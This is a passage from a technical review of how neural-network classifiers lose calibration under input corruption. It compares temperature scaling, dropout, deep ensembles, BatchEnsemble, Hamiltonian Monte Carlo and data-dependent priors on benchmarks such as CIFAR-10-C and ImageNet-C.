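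The theorem does not cover transformers either, because they are not piecewise affine. Their attention layers multiply functions of the input by one another, and layer normalisation rescales the features of each input to a fixed mean and spread. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation keeps the logits bounded, which rules out arbitrarily high confidence. This protection is weak, because a two-class network whose logit cannot exceed 8 can still be 99.97% confident. Layer normalisation also discards information about size. For example, the features (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) become identical, so the unusually large size of the second input is lost to later layers. Batch normalisation, by contrast, uses fixed statistics after training, so the network remains piecewise affine.

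Ordinary distribution shift also differs in kind from scaling. Blur, for example, replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, which makes the image more uniform and keeps every value within the original range. A guarantee for scaled inputs therefore doesn't apply to blurred images. In the last-layer experiments of Kristiadi and colleagues, the gap between methods was large at extreme distance and small on real photographs. On noise scaled up by 2,000, the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence was 98% with temperature scaling and 17% with the Laplace approximation. On photographs of house numbers, it was 55% and 46%. A random CIFAR-10 image received higher confidence than a random house number 96.1% of the time with temperature scaling and 96.4% of the time with Laplace.

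Rashid and colleagues also measured calibration on CIFAR-10 images with increasing levels of corruption. The standard network's ECE rose the most. Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on a large collection of unrelated images, had the lowest ECE. However, it has no guarantee about confidence far from the training data, and it rejected none of the unfamiliar inputs in the test with noise scaled up by 10,000.

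## Benchmarks that corrupt the inputs step by step

The proofs do not cover blur, noise or fog, so researchers measure the effect of these distortions directly. In a graded benchmark, they train a classifier on clean data and test it at each corruption severity without retraining or recalibrating it. The benchmark therefore measures how quickly the gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy grows as severity increases.

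### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues at Google and DeepMind set the pattern for most later tests. They compared seven classification methods: an ordinary single network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, a deep ensemble of ten networks, and two variants that apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. The last-layer variants need less computation because they run most of the network once per input and repeat only the final step. The comparison left out methods that train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, because those methods have information that the others lack.

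For photographs, the team used a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, including several kinds of noise and blur, at five severities each. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich had designed these distortions, and the corrupted datasets are called CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The other tests used handwritten digits, news text, advertising clicks and bacterial DNA. Except on ImageNet, the researchers tuned every method's settings for the best log-likelihood on held-out clean data. They published their code and predictions. A later re-analysis tested the same networks with posterior predictive checks, which compare real data with data simulated from a model.

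### Photographs

The appendix gives quartiles of ECE over the 80 corrupted versions of each test set, so each quartile pools all corruption types and severities. An upper quartile of 0.288 means ECE was at least 0.288 on about 20 of the 80 versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
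|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
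| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

With an ECE of 0.288, a network that is right 55% of the time could have a mean confidence of nearly 84%. Averaging ten networks reduced the loss of calibration but did not prevent it. The ensemble's upper-quartile ECE was 0.110 on CIFAR-10 and 0.053 on ImageNet, which is 62% and 68% lower than the single network's.

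The ensemble's advantage appeared only under stronger corruption. At low severities, Ovadia and colleagues found similarly low ECE for most methods. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling and dropout both had a lower first-quartile ECE than the ensemble, and dropout's median was slightly lower too. Testing only on lightly blurred images would have given little reason to train ten networks.

Dropout's good ECE on ImageNet is partly misleading, because its Brier score was worse than the single network's at all three quartiles (0.577, 0.754 and 0.922, compared with 0.553, 0.733 and 0.914). The Brier score also measures how well predictions distinguish between cases, so dropout probably matched confidence to accuracy better but made the predictions less informative. The ensemble had the best Brier score at every quartile on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, variational inference came second at the upper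 quartile (0.604, compared with 0.572 for the ensemble and 0.633 for dropout), but the researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet.

The last-layer methods often helped little or not at all. The paper describes them as worse than the single network on shifted images, and on CIFAR-10 that holds for five of their six ECE quartiles. On ImageNet, last-layer dropout did about as well as temperature scaling, whereas last-layer variational inference improved only the upper quartile and had the worst Brier score of all. On CIFAR-10, using a Gaussian process as the last layer did no better. A likely reason is that every random draw of the last layer receives the same features. If blurring an image of a dog gives it features typical of a cat, all the draws classify those same features, so their predictions are unlikely to differ much.

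### Why a temperature fitted on clean data falls short

Temperature scaling gives low ECE on clean images and under mild corruption, but ECE climbs steeply as the corruption becomes more severe. Fitting $T$ on clean data corrects the network's overconfidence on that data, but more corrupted images usually need a larger correction.

Suppose a two-class network typically has a gap of 4 between its logits on clean images, which gives a confidence of 0.98, but it is right only 93.5% of the time. Dividing the logits by a temperature of $T = 1.5$ reduces the gap to 2.67 and the confidence to 0.935, which matches the accuracy. If fog then reduces the typical gap to 3 before scaling and accuracy to 65%, the same $T$ gives a confidence of 0.88, which is 23 points too high. The right temperature for foggy images would be about 4.8, but fitting it requires labelled foggy images.

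On handwritten digits, every method except the plain single network had a better Brier score under shift than temperature scaling. On the advertising data, temperature scaling had a median ECE of 0.113, worse than the unscaled network's 0.097. This could happen if the network was slightly underconfident on clean data, since the fitted $T$ would then be below 1 and raise confidence everywhere. Temperature scaling did well in one test, giving the highest entropy of any method when the CIFAR-10 networks processed photographs of house numbers.

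Later work has confirmed the main result. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that calibration error on CIFAR-100-C rose with severity for every method tested, including the adaptive version of temperature scaling that it proposes. Temperature scaling and two related corrections often improved on the uncorrected network, but their performance fell substantially under severe corruption, particularly noise. The adaptive version had the lowest average ECE at all five severities and was fitted without any unfamiliar data.

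Temperature scaling also failed to help in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), which tested two small models that process images and text on images degraded step by step. According to the paper, it failed because changing the temperature redistributes probability but adds no information for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Digits, advertising clicks, news and bacteria

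On MNIST, Ovadia and colleagues rotated the digits or moved them sideways by increasing amounts. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but by far the best Brier score under heavy shift. It was the least confident method overall and the most accurate on the predictions it was confident about. Most methods also made highly confident predictions on images of letters, even though no digit label could be right. Rotation is an imperfect form of covariate shift because it can change the correct label, as when a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. The researchers also warn that methods ranked differently on other datasets, so a method that does well on MNIST still needs testing elsewhere.

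The advertising test used 37 million examples from the company Criteo. The network predicts whether somebody will click on an ad from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and about a quarter of the examples are clicks. To create shift, the researchers randomized each categorical value with a probability that they raised step by step. This roughly imitates a service in which categories appear and disappear over time.

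Dropout had the lowest upper-quartile ECE here, at 0.116, followed by the single network at 0.135, the ensemble at 0.141 and temperature scaling at 0.149. The ensemble did better on the Brier score, with a median of 0.366 compared with 0.373 for dropout and 0.385 for the single network. Dropout overtook it only when more than 60% of the values were random. The ensemble also beat the other methods over most of the range on the reliability term of the Brier score, which, like ECE, measures calibration. Whether ensembles are better calibrated on this dataset therefore depends on the measure used.

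No method performed well under heavy scrambling. As these tables calculate the Brier score, always predicting the overall click rate scores about 0.38. Dropout had the lowest upper quartile of the seven methods, at 0.393, so each method did worse than this constant forecast on at least a quarter of the scrambled test sets. A system that went back to predicting the overall click rate when its inputs looked unfamiliar would have done better than each method on those sets.

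Variational inference failed on the advertising data. Its ECE was 0.254 and its Brier score 0.512 at all three quartiles, regardless of the shift. A network that gave every ad a click probability close to zero would get almost exactly the same scores.

For news text, the team trained a recurrent network on ten topics from the 20 Newsgroups collection and tested it on the other ten and on unrelated sentences from another collection. No label is correct for either kind of text, so a model should respond with higher entropy. Most methods gave the highest entropy on the unrelated sentences, but only the ensemble consistently gave higher entropy on the ten new topics, which are more similar to the training topics. Temperature scaling barely raised the entropy. The last-layer methods gave more confident wrong answers than the single network, especially on the unrelated sentences.

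In a similar test on DNA sequences, the networks learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria with about 80% accuracy, then received a mixture of sequences from these classes and from 60 unknown ones. The ensemble again did best, but even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

That percentage depends on the mixture of known and unknown bacteria, because every prediction about an unknown bacterium counts as wrong. If a network is at least 90% confident on 70 of 100 known sequences, 67 of them correctly, and on 35 of 100 unknown ones, its accuracy on confident predictions is 64%. With only ten unknown sequences and the same rates of confident predictions, it would be about 91%. The test therefore shows that the networks often gave high confidence to unknown bacteria, but the 65% would not apply where unknown bacteria are rarer.

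### Ensemble size and network width

Training and running ten networks takes a lot of compute, so Ovadia and colleagues tested how many are necessary. They evaluated ensembles of up to 50 members on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with Gaussian blur. The Brier score kept improving as the ensemble grew, but most of the gain came from the first five members.

For dropout and variational inference, improvements also became small after about five samples, although the main benchmark used 128. Extra samples had little effect on the last-layer methods. In *BatchEnsemble*, Wen, Tran and Ba (2020) found no significant difference between 8 and 128 dropout samples. The walking policy of Wang and colleagues would need 400 passes a second with 8 samples, instead of 6,400 with 128.

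An ensemble's advantage over a single network might come from having many more weights rather than from disagreement between its members. To check this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single CIFAR-10 network and in the dropout network. At medium and high severities, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals.

Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights in most convolutional layers, so the wide network was about as large as an ensemble of four ordinary networks and much smaller than an ensemble of ten. But an ensemble of four would already have much of the benefit of ten, so the check is still evidence against size as the main explanation, at least for this architecture. Later experiments have examined more closely whether larger single networks can match ensembles.

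*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, attributes much of the apparent advantage of ensembles to the extra computation spent on training them. It recommends comparing methods with equal computation where possible, which the 2019 benchmark and most later tests did not do.

### BatchEnsemble, a cheaper ensemble

BatchEnsemble is an early attempt to keep the benefits of an ensemble at close to the cost of one network. All members share one weight matrix $W$ in each layer. Member $i$ has two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and uses the weights

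$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top,$$

where $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. In effect, each member rescales the inputs and outputs of the layer differently. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks store 1,048,576 weights, while a BatchEnsemble of four stores 266,240. A graphics processor can also compute all the members' predictions in a single pass.

Wen and colleagues repeated the corruption test on CIFAR-10 with networks that had four times the usual number of filters. BatchEnsemble and dropout had similar accuracy at every severity, but BatchEnsemble had lower average ECE as severity increased. The two methods combined performed close to an ordinary ensemble of four networks. On clean CIFAR-10 images, ECE was 3.27% for the single network, 2.89% for dropout, 2.37% for BatchEnsemble and 2.32% for the ordinary ensemble. On clean CIFAR-100 images, BatchEnsemble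 reduced ECE by much less, from 9.28% to 8.89%, while the ordinary ensemble reached 6.82%.

These results did not hold in a smaller network. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) followed the 2019 protocol with an 18-layer network, four ensemble members and four dropout samples, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, a difference that is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

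| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, severity 5 | Accuracy, severity 5 | Disagreement, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 55.8% | – |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.088 |
| Ensemble of four | 0.007 | 0.206 | 57.5% | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble of four | 0.032 | 0.308 | 54.7% | 0.008 |

BatchEnsemble was barely better calibrated than the single network, and its members hardly disagreed. In a follow-up on handwritten digits, its members made nearly identical predictions on clean, corrupted and completely unfamiliar images, while the members of an ordinary ensemble often differed. Multiplying by $r_i s_i^\top$ can produce only a tiny part of the weight settings available to separate networks, which may be why the members stay similar. A variant that changed the convolution filters more directly reduced the severity-5 ECE to 0.275 but also reduced accuracy to 52.1%.

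Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the conflict with the 2020 results largely to scale. The earlier networks were wider and deeper and trained for 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. But the single network in the 2020 comparison was as wide as BatchEnsemble, so width alone cannot explain why BatchEnsemble improved on it. BatchEnsemble trained for 50% longer than that single network, but so did dropout, which still had a higher ECE on clean images. Perhaps the members only become different enough from one another in large networks, but neither study tests this.

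BatchEnsemble also saved little training time; its main saving was in memory. When every member saw all the data, training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for four separate networks and 15 for one.

The same experiment supports the 2019 ranking of the standard methods and shows that confidence falls more slowly than accuracy. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so at severity 5 the single network's mean confidence was at most 88% and the ensemble's at most 78%. If both were overconfident at almost every confidence level, as seems likely under such heavy corruption, these limits are close to the actual values. Between clean images and severity 5, both lost about 38 points of accuracy, while mean confidence would have fallen by about 9 points for the single network and 17 for the ensemble. The ensemble's drop in confidence would then be roughly twice the single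 network's, but still less than half the drop in accuracy it should have matched.

### The same test on newer networks

The networks in the 2019 image tests were all convolutional. Transformers have since become common for images, and tests show that they also lose calibration as the corruption gets more severe. In *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on CIFAR-10 and applied 19 corruption types at five severities, with five runs per method. They report the mean ECE at each severity, whereas the 2019 results were given as pooled quartiles.

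| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, accuracy | 71.5% | 68.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% | 56.4% | 50.3% |
| Standard transformer, ECE | 0.065 | 0.079 | 0.106 | 0.131 | 0.164 | 0.209 |
| SNGP, ECE | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.107 | 0.132 | 0.163 | 0.207 |
| Sparse Gaussian process attention, ECE | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.130 | 0.161 |
| Random-feature Gaussian process attention, ECE | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.123 | 0.160 |

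The standard transformer's ECE more than tripled, rising at every step without levelling off. SNGP, a distance-aware method, had almost the same ECE as the standard transformer at every severity. The other two methods treat the attention layers as Gaussian processes, which gives each patch of the image its own variance. They were better calibrated, but their ECE was still about 0.16 at severity 5. The sparse version was less accurate than the standard transformer, at 66.5% on clean images and 44.1% at severity 5.

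These results support the 2019 finding that calibration on clean data does not predict calibration under shift. The sparse version had the lowest ECE on clean images, about half that of the random-feature version, but it was already behind at severity 1. Mahfoozi and colleagues tested dropout and temperature scaling only on clean images, where both had nearly the same ECE as the standard transformer. They did not include a deep ensemble, so they did not test whether ensembles keep their lead when the networks are transformers.

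*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) includes such a benchmark, ImageNet-C. The deep ensemble's accuracy fell from 73.1% at severity 1 to 36.0% at severity 5, while its Brier score rose from 0.38 to 0.76. It had the highest mean accuracy across severities of all the methods tested, at 57.1%. An ensemble that needs less compute, made by removing different attention heads from a transformer, averaged 56.5% and was slightly more accurate than the deep ensemble at the two highest severities. The two ensembles' Brier scores were also very close. The paper treats this as equal calibration, but two methods can have the same Brier score and still differ in calibration and accuracy.

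This somewhat changes the practical lesson of the 2019 benchmark. Deep ensembles remain hard to beat, but a method may be able to come close without several complete networks. In the ImageNet-C comparison, the pruned ensemble was consistently more accurate than the other efficient methods, including BatchEnsemble, and its Brier scores were equal or better. How the members share weights therefore seems to matter, as well as how many they share.

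The ranking of methods that need less compute is less stable. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compared dropout, a Laplace approximation and a new method that randomises the network's activation functions. The tests used CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise at severities 1, 3 and 5. At severity 1 the new method had the best Brier score. At severities 3 and 5 dropout was the most accurate, possibly because training with missing units makes a network less sensitive to noise. The best method at severity 5 also depended on the metric. The new method had the best ECE and NLL, but the Laplace approximation had the best Brier score despite much lower accuracy.

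## Experiments on why Bayesian averaging and ensembles help or fail

The Bayesian methods in the corruption benchmarks all approximate the posterior, some of them crudely. They might lose calibration because of the approximation, and if so, a more accurate one would fix the problem. The members of a deep ensemble disagree more on shifted inputs, but a single larger network might be just as informative and robust. Experiments from 2021 and 2022 tested both possibilities.

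### Sampling the posterior more faithfully

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws weights from the posterior by simulating a ball rolling across a landscape where lower ground represents more probable weights. Each draw begins with a push in a random direction. The algorithm then calculates the ball's path in many small steps, each using the gradient over the entire training set. At the end of the path, it accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that corrects for errors in the calculated path. Over a long enough run, it visits each region of weights in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

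Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10. They set the length of each path to π/2 times the prior's standard deviation, which would give exact samples if the posterior were a spherical Gaussian. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 steps, and every step needed the gradient over 40,960 images. A sample took about an hour on 512 TPU chips. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, which gave 720 networks. In total, this took the equivalent of more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for the ordinary network. They present HMC as a tool for studying the posterior and consider it impractical for most real uses.

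HMC is the best available reference for the posterior, but nobody can prove that an HMC run has covered all of it. The standard check compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. By this check, the chains gave consistent values for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, although some individual weights clearly differed between chains.

The comparison included stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that needs much less computation, uses small batches of data and omits the accept-or-reject step. The last column averages accuracy over all corruption types and severities of CIFAR-10-C.

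| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |

HMC was the most accurate of these methods on clean images, but corruption lowered its accuracy by 19 points, compared with 10 to 13 for the others. Averaged over all severities, HMC was about as accurate as the single network, and at high severities it was less accurate. The gap was largest at the strongest pixelation, where HMC classified 44% of images correctly and the MAP estimate 69%, even though the objects were still clearly recognisable.

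Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the good results of approximate Bayesian methods on corrupted images may be a sign that they approximate the posterior badly. As further evidence, they cite two refined versions of SGLD that matched HMC's predictions on corrupted images more closely than plain SGLD did but were less accurate, at 76.4% and 73.4%. This evidence is weaker than the main result because HMC is often wrong on corrupted images, so a method can match it more closely by making more of the same mistakes. On clean images, only one of the two versions was closer to HMC than plain SGLD was.

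### Calibration under corruption

Lower accuracy does not by itself make a network overconfident, so these results leave the question of calibration open.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network was very overconfident, while HMC was slightly underconfident. Many individual HMC draws were also overconfident. For some images, some draws gave the true class a probability near 1 and others near 0, so the average was in between. On corrupted images, HMC had poor accuracy and log-likelihood, but its ECE was better than other methods' in some cases and worse in others.

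*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with a small convolutional network. Averaged over the corruptions, HMC had better log-likelihood and ECE than the MAP estimate. But it was much worse than a deep ensemble of ten on both measures under heavy corruption, and worse than even the MAP estimate on both under the strongest pixelation and impulse noise. For the 20-layer network, HMC's average log-likelihood at severity 5 was slightly worse than the MAP estimate's.

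More faithful inference therefore improved calibration somewhat over a single small network, but an ensemble of ten did better under heavy corruption and needed far less computation. This is consistent with the proofs that Gaussian weights limit confidence far from the data, because a network can still be overconfident if its accuracy falls faster than its confidence.

HMC was slightly better than the deep ensemble at detecting wholly unfamiliar images, as measured by the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image receives higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, this probability was 88% for HMC, 85% for the deep ensemble and 99% for a specialised method based on distances between features. With CIFAR-100 images, the figures were 85.7%, 85.3% and 88%, respectively. A fallback triggered by low confidence would therefore have been slightly better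 at rejecting house numbers with HMC than with the ensemble, although HMC made more errors on distorted versions of familiar objects.

### A pixel that is always black

In the follow-up study, Izmailov and colleagues trace the loss of accuracy to weights that the training data never constrain. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so some pixels near the edge have the value zero in every training image. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit in the first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. For an always-black pixel, the product is zero whatever the weight is, so the weight has no effect on how well the network fits the data. Call this weight $w$ and all the other weights $W'$. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the others, Bayes' rule gives

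$$p(W', w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid W')\,p(W')\,p(w).$$

The data $\mathcal{D}$ appear only in the first factor, which does not contain $w$. The posterior of $w$ therefore equals its prior, and more images of the same kind cannot change that. Every HMC draw gives the pixel a new random weight.

This does no harm until the pixel lights up. Suppose 100 such pixels take the value 3 and the prior standard deviation is 0.1, as in the MNIST experiments. Together they add noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the input of each hidden unit. The noise is symmetric around zero, so averaging over many draws would remove it if it went straight to the output, but the ReLU sets negative values to zero and so prevents the noise from cancelling out. A unit that should output 0 outputs 1.2 on average, and one that should output 2 outputs about 2.45. The difference between them, which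 later layers use to recognise the digit, shrinks from 2 to about 1.3. In any single draw, the noise is typically larger than that difference.

The random signal is a property of the posterior, so drawing more samples does not remove it. On brightened digits, a fully connected network was 22.3% accurate when averaged over 100 HMC draws and 23.4% accurate when averaged over 1,200. The follow-up study also proves that, under certain conditions on the weights, a bright enough pixel makes a draw's predicted class depend only on its weights and not on the rest of the image.

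This may explain why HMC's calibration worsened less consistently than its accuracy. Different draws have different random weights, so their predictions can spread over several classes, which lowers the average confidence. If they spread evenly over ten classes, confidence and accuracy would both be about 10%, so the averaged prediction would be calibrated but no better than chance. If the later layers instead map most random signals to the same class, the averaged prediction would be confident and usually wrong. The argument does not determine which of these happens for a given corruption.

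MAP training avoids the problem because it sets each unconstrained weight to its most probable value, which is zero under a zero-mean Gaussian prior. In practice, weight decay shrinks the weight towards zero because the data provide no opposing gradient. When the pixel is nonzero, it is multiplied by a weight of zero, so the prediction stays the same.

### Other dependencies in the data

Permanently black pixels are easy to find and remove. The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data. Suppose two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in training. Their contribution to a hidden unit is

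$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = \frac{(w_1+w_2)(x_1+x_2)}{2} + \frac{(w_1-w_2)(x_1-x_2)}{2}.$$

The last term is zero on all the training data, so the data constrain the sum of the weights but leave their difference at its prior distribution. Two sensors on the same robot joint provide roughly this kind of input. If one sensor drifts by 0.2, the Bayesian average gains a random term proportional to the drift. A MAP estimate gives the two sensors equal weights, which removes the random term, but the first term still shifts as if both readings had drifted by 0.1. MAP training therefore only partly protects the network against a faulty sensor.

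In a convolutional network, the first layer applies the same small filter at every position, so a dark corner matters less than whether some weighted sum of pixels is constant across all the patches the filter covers. This explains why some corruptions do more damage than others. Moving a digit sideways barely changes the collection of patches, and the convolutional Bayesian network coped well with it. Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently, so any such sum stops being constant.

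Several experiments support this explanation. Izmailov and colleagues broke the training images down into directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Along nearly constant directions, the HMC weights almost exactly followed their prior distribution, while the MAP weights were close to zero. They then added noise to the test digits along either the 50 most variable or the 50 least variable directions. HMC and MAP were about equally robust to noise along the most variable directions, but only MAP remained very accurate with noise along the least variable ones.

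The team also trained non-Bayesian networks without weight decay, so that unconstrained weights kept their random starting values, and varied the size of those values. On most corruptions, networks with smaller starting weights were more accurate. Standard training without weight decay was competitive because its starting weights are already small. Random values in unconstrained weights therefore appear to do harm whether they come from a posterior or from the start of training.

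Very small training sets leave many more directions constant, and with them the Bayesian network did worse even on uncorrupted digits. With 50 training examples, HMC was 53.4% accurate and MAP 66.4%. With 100 examples, the figures were 65.4% and 74.3%, and with 1,000 there was practically no difference. Yet a common reason for using Bayesian methods is to handle uncertainty when data are scarce.

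The experiments did not use data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as shifts or crops) because it does not fit neatly into Bayes' rule. Random shifts would give some border pixels nonzero values during training and so constrain the weights attached to them. The damage might therefore be smaller in networks trained with augmentation, as is usual, but the study does not test this.

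### Why cruder approximations do better

Each member of a deep ensemble is approximately a MAP estimate, so its weights for unused directions are close to zero, and the ensemble average is also robust to changes along those directions. Monte Carlo dropout also starts from something close to a MAP estimate. If brightening a black pixel does not affect the full network, it should still have no effect when some units are switched off.

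Mean-field variational inference treats weights as independent. This restriction made it too confident between clusters of data but also partly protects it from the problem HMC has. In the example of the two equal inputs, the data fix the sum $w_1 + w_2$ tightly and leave the difference free. Because the sum and difference of independent weights have the same variance, mean-field inference must keep the difference narrow to keep the sum narrow. For a single black pixel, the restriction has no such effect, so mean-field inference matches the prior and has the same problem as HMC.

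The follow-up study compared the methods on handwritten digits with a small fully connected network:

| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Brightness | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 98.5% | 70.6% | 86.7% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Mean-field inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 82.1% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

Mean-field inference performed much better than HMC on noise, as the argument predicts. It also beat the MAP estimate on brightness and stripes. The argument does not explain this second result, because MAP weights along unused directions are already near zero.

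Lowering the posterior's temperature also departs from exact Bayesian inference. It raises the posterior to a power greater than 1, which concentrates the samples around the most probable weights. This is not the same as temperature scaling. In the sampling study, a very low temperature made HMC about as robust to noisy digits as ordinary training, and Izmailov and colleagues expected a similar improvement on CIFAR-10-C. The follow-up found that a lower temperature helped against noise in CIFAR-10-C but improved results only marginally across all the corruptions.

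### Priors that suppress unused directions

If the trouble comes from prior variance in directions that the data never use, a different prior should remove it. The *EmpCov* prior that Izmailov and colleagues propose gives the first-layer weights the distribution

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A direction along which the inputs have variance $s^2$ gets a prior variance of $\alpha s^2 + \epsilon$. For an always-black pixel this is just $\epsilon$, so every draw gives it a weight close to zero. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

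With a convolutional network on digits, *EmpCov* raised HMC's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. On CIFAR-10, it was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched a deep ensemble on log-likelihood and ECE. This is the study's strongest evidence that the choice of prior can repair calibration as well as accuracy. Even with *EmpCov*, HMC still did worse than MAP on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

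*EmpCov* hardly helped the convolutional network on brightened or foggy digits. These corruptions raise the average pixel value, and adding a constant $c$ to every pixel adds $c$ times the sum of a filter's weights to that filter's entire output. If the 25 weights of a filter keep their prior standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.5. The brightness corruption raises the average by 1.44, so the filter's output typically shifts up or down by about 0.72. If it shifts down far enough, the ReLU sets the whole output to zero and the feature is lost. A second prior, *SumFilter*, pulls each filter's sum towards zero. With this prior, HMC matched or beat MAP on all the digit corruptions except impulse noise and images reduced to their outlines, although the prior did not improve accuracy under Gaussian noise.

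Both priors target particular kinds of shift. In another experiment, ten pixels in each training image revealed the digit's class, but the test images lacked this clue. *EmpCov* lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. The revealing pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed large weights on them.

Suppressing unused directions also makes it harder for a system to recognise unfamiliar inputs. In a Bayesian model that is linear in its weights, the random weight of an input that was always black in training averages out. When that input becomes active, the mean prediction stays the same and the variance rises, which can trigger a fallback. A MAP estimate gives the same answer with the same confidence as before. So does a last-layer Laplace approximation built on it, because the features that reach the last layer have not changed. The Danish thesis of 2026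 described earlier takes the opposite approach to *EmpCov* and keeps variance only in the unused directions. Uncertainty in these directions can be useful, provided it does not also spoil the mean prediction.

### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty in two

A deep ensemble can be uncertain because each member is unsure or because confident members disagree. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separate the two. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ over $C$ classes as

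$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i^2,$$

which is the probability that two labels drawn at random from $p$ differ. For an ensemble with members $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average prediction $\bar p$,

$$U(\bar p) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} \text{Var}_m\bigl[p_{m,i}\bigr] + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m).$$

The first term is diversity, the variance of the members' probabilities, and the second is the members' average uncertainty. If two members both predict (0.7, 0.3), the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.42 and its diversity is zero. If one predicts (1, 0) and the other (0.4, 0.6), the ensemble's average prediction and uncertainty are the same, but diversity accounts for 0.18 of the 0.42.

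Many researchers interpret an ensemble's diversity as epistemic uncertainty and its members' average uncertainty as aleatoric. If this is correct, diversity should be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones with the same average uncertainty. For example, a blurry picture from the training distribution and a sharp picture of something new might produce the same average uncertainty, but the members' predictions should differ more on the new one.

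Abe and colleagues tested this with ensembles of ten architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. As in earlier work, diversity was higher on shifted images. But when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, diversity was almost the same, differing by around 1% in their main examples. Diversity rose on shifted data because the individual members were less certain on it.

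This result is not mathematically necessary, since two members that predict (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no individual uncertainty but a diversity of 0.5. In a small example with a Gaussian process, which has an exact posterior, Abe and colleagues found that the posterior variance was much higher away from the data, even at points with the same noise level. This is the pattern expected under the epistemic reading.

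If the match is exact, diversity cannot help to tell shifted inputs from familiar ones once the average uncertainty is known. Write $v$ for diversity and $u$ for the members' average uncertainty. The evidence that an input is shifted is the ratio

$$\frac{p(u,v \mid \text{shifted})}{p(u,v \mid \text{familiar})} = \frac{p(u \mid \text{shifted})}{p(u \mid \text{familiar})} \cdot \frac{p(v \mid u, \text{shifted})}{p(v \mid u, \text{familiar})}.$$

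When the last fraction equals 1, only $u$ matters, so a fallback trigger based on disagreement would detect shift no better than one based on average member uncertainty.
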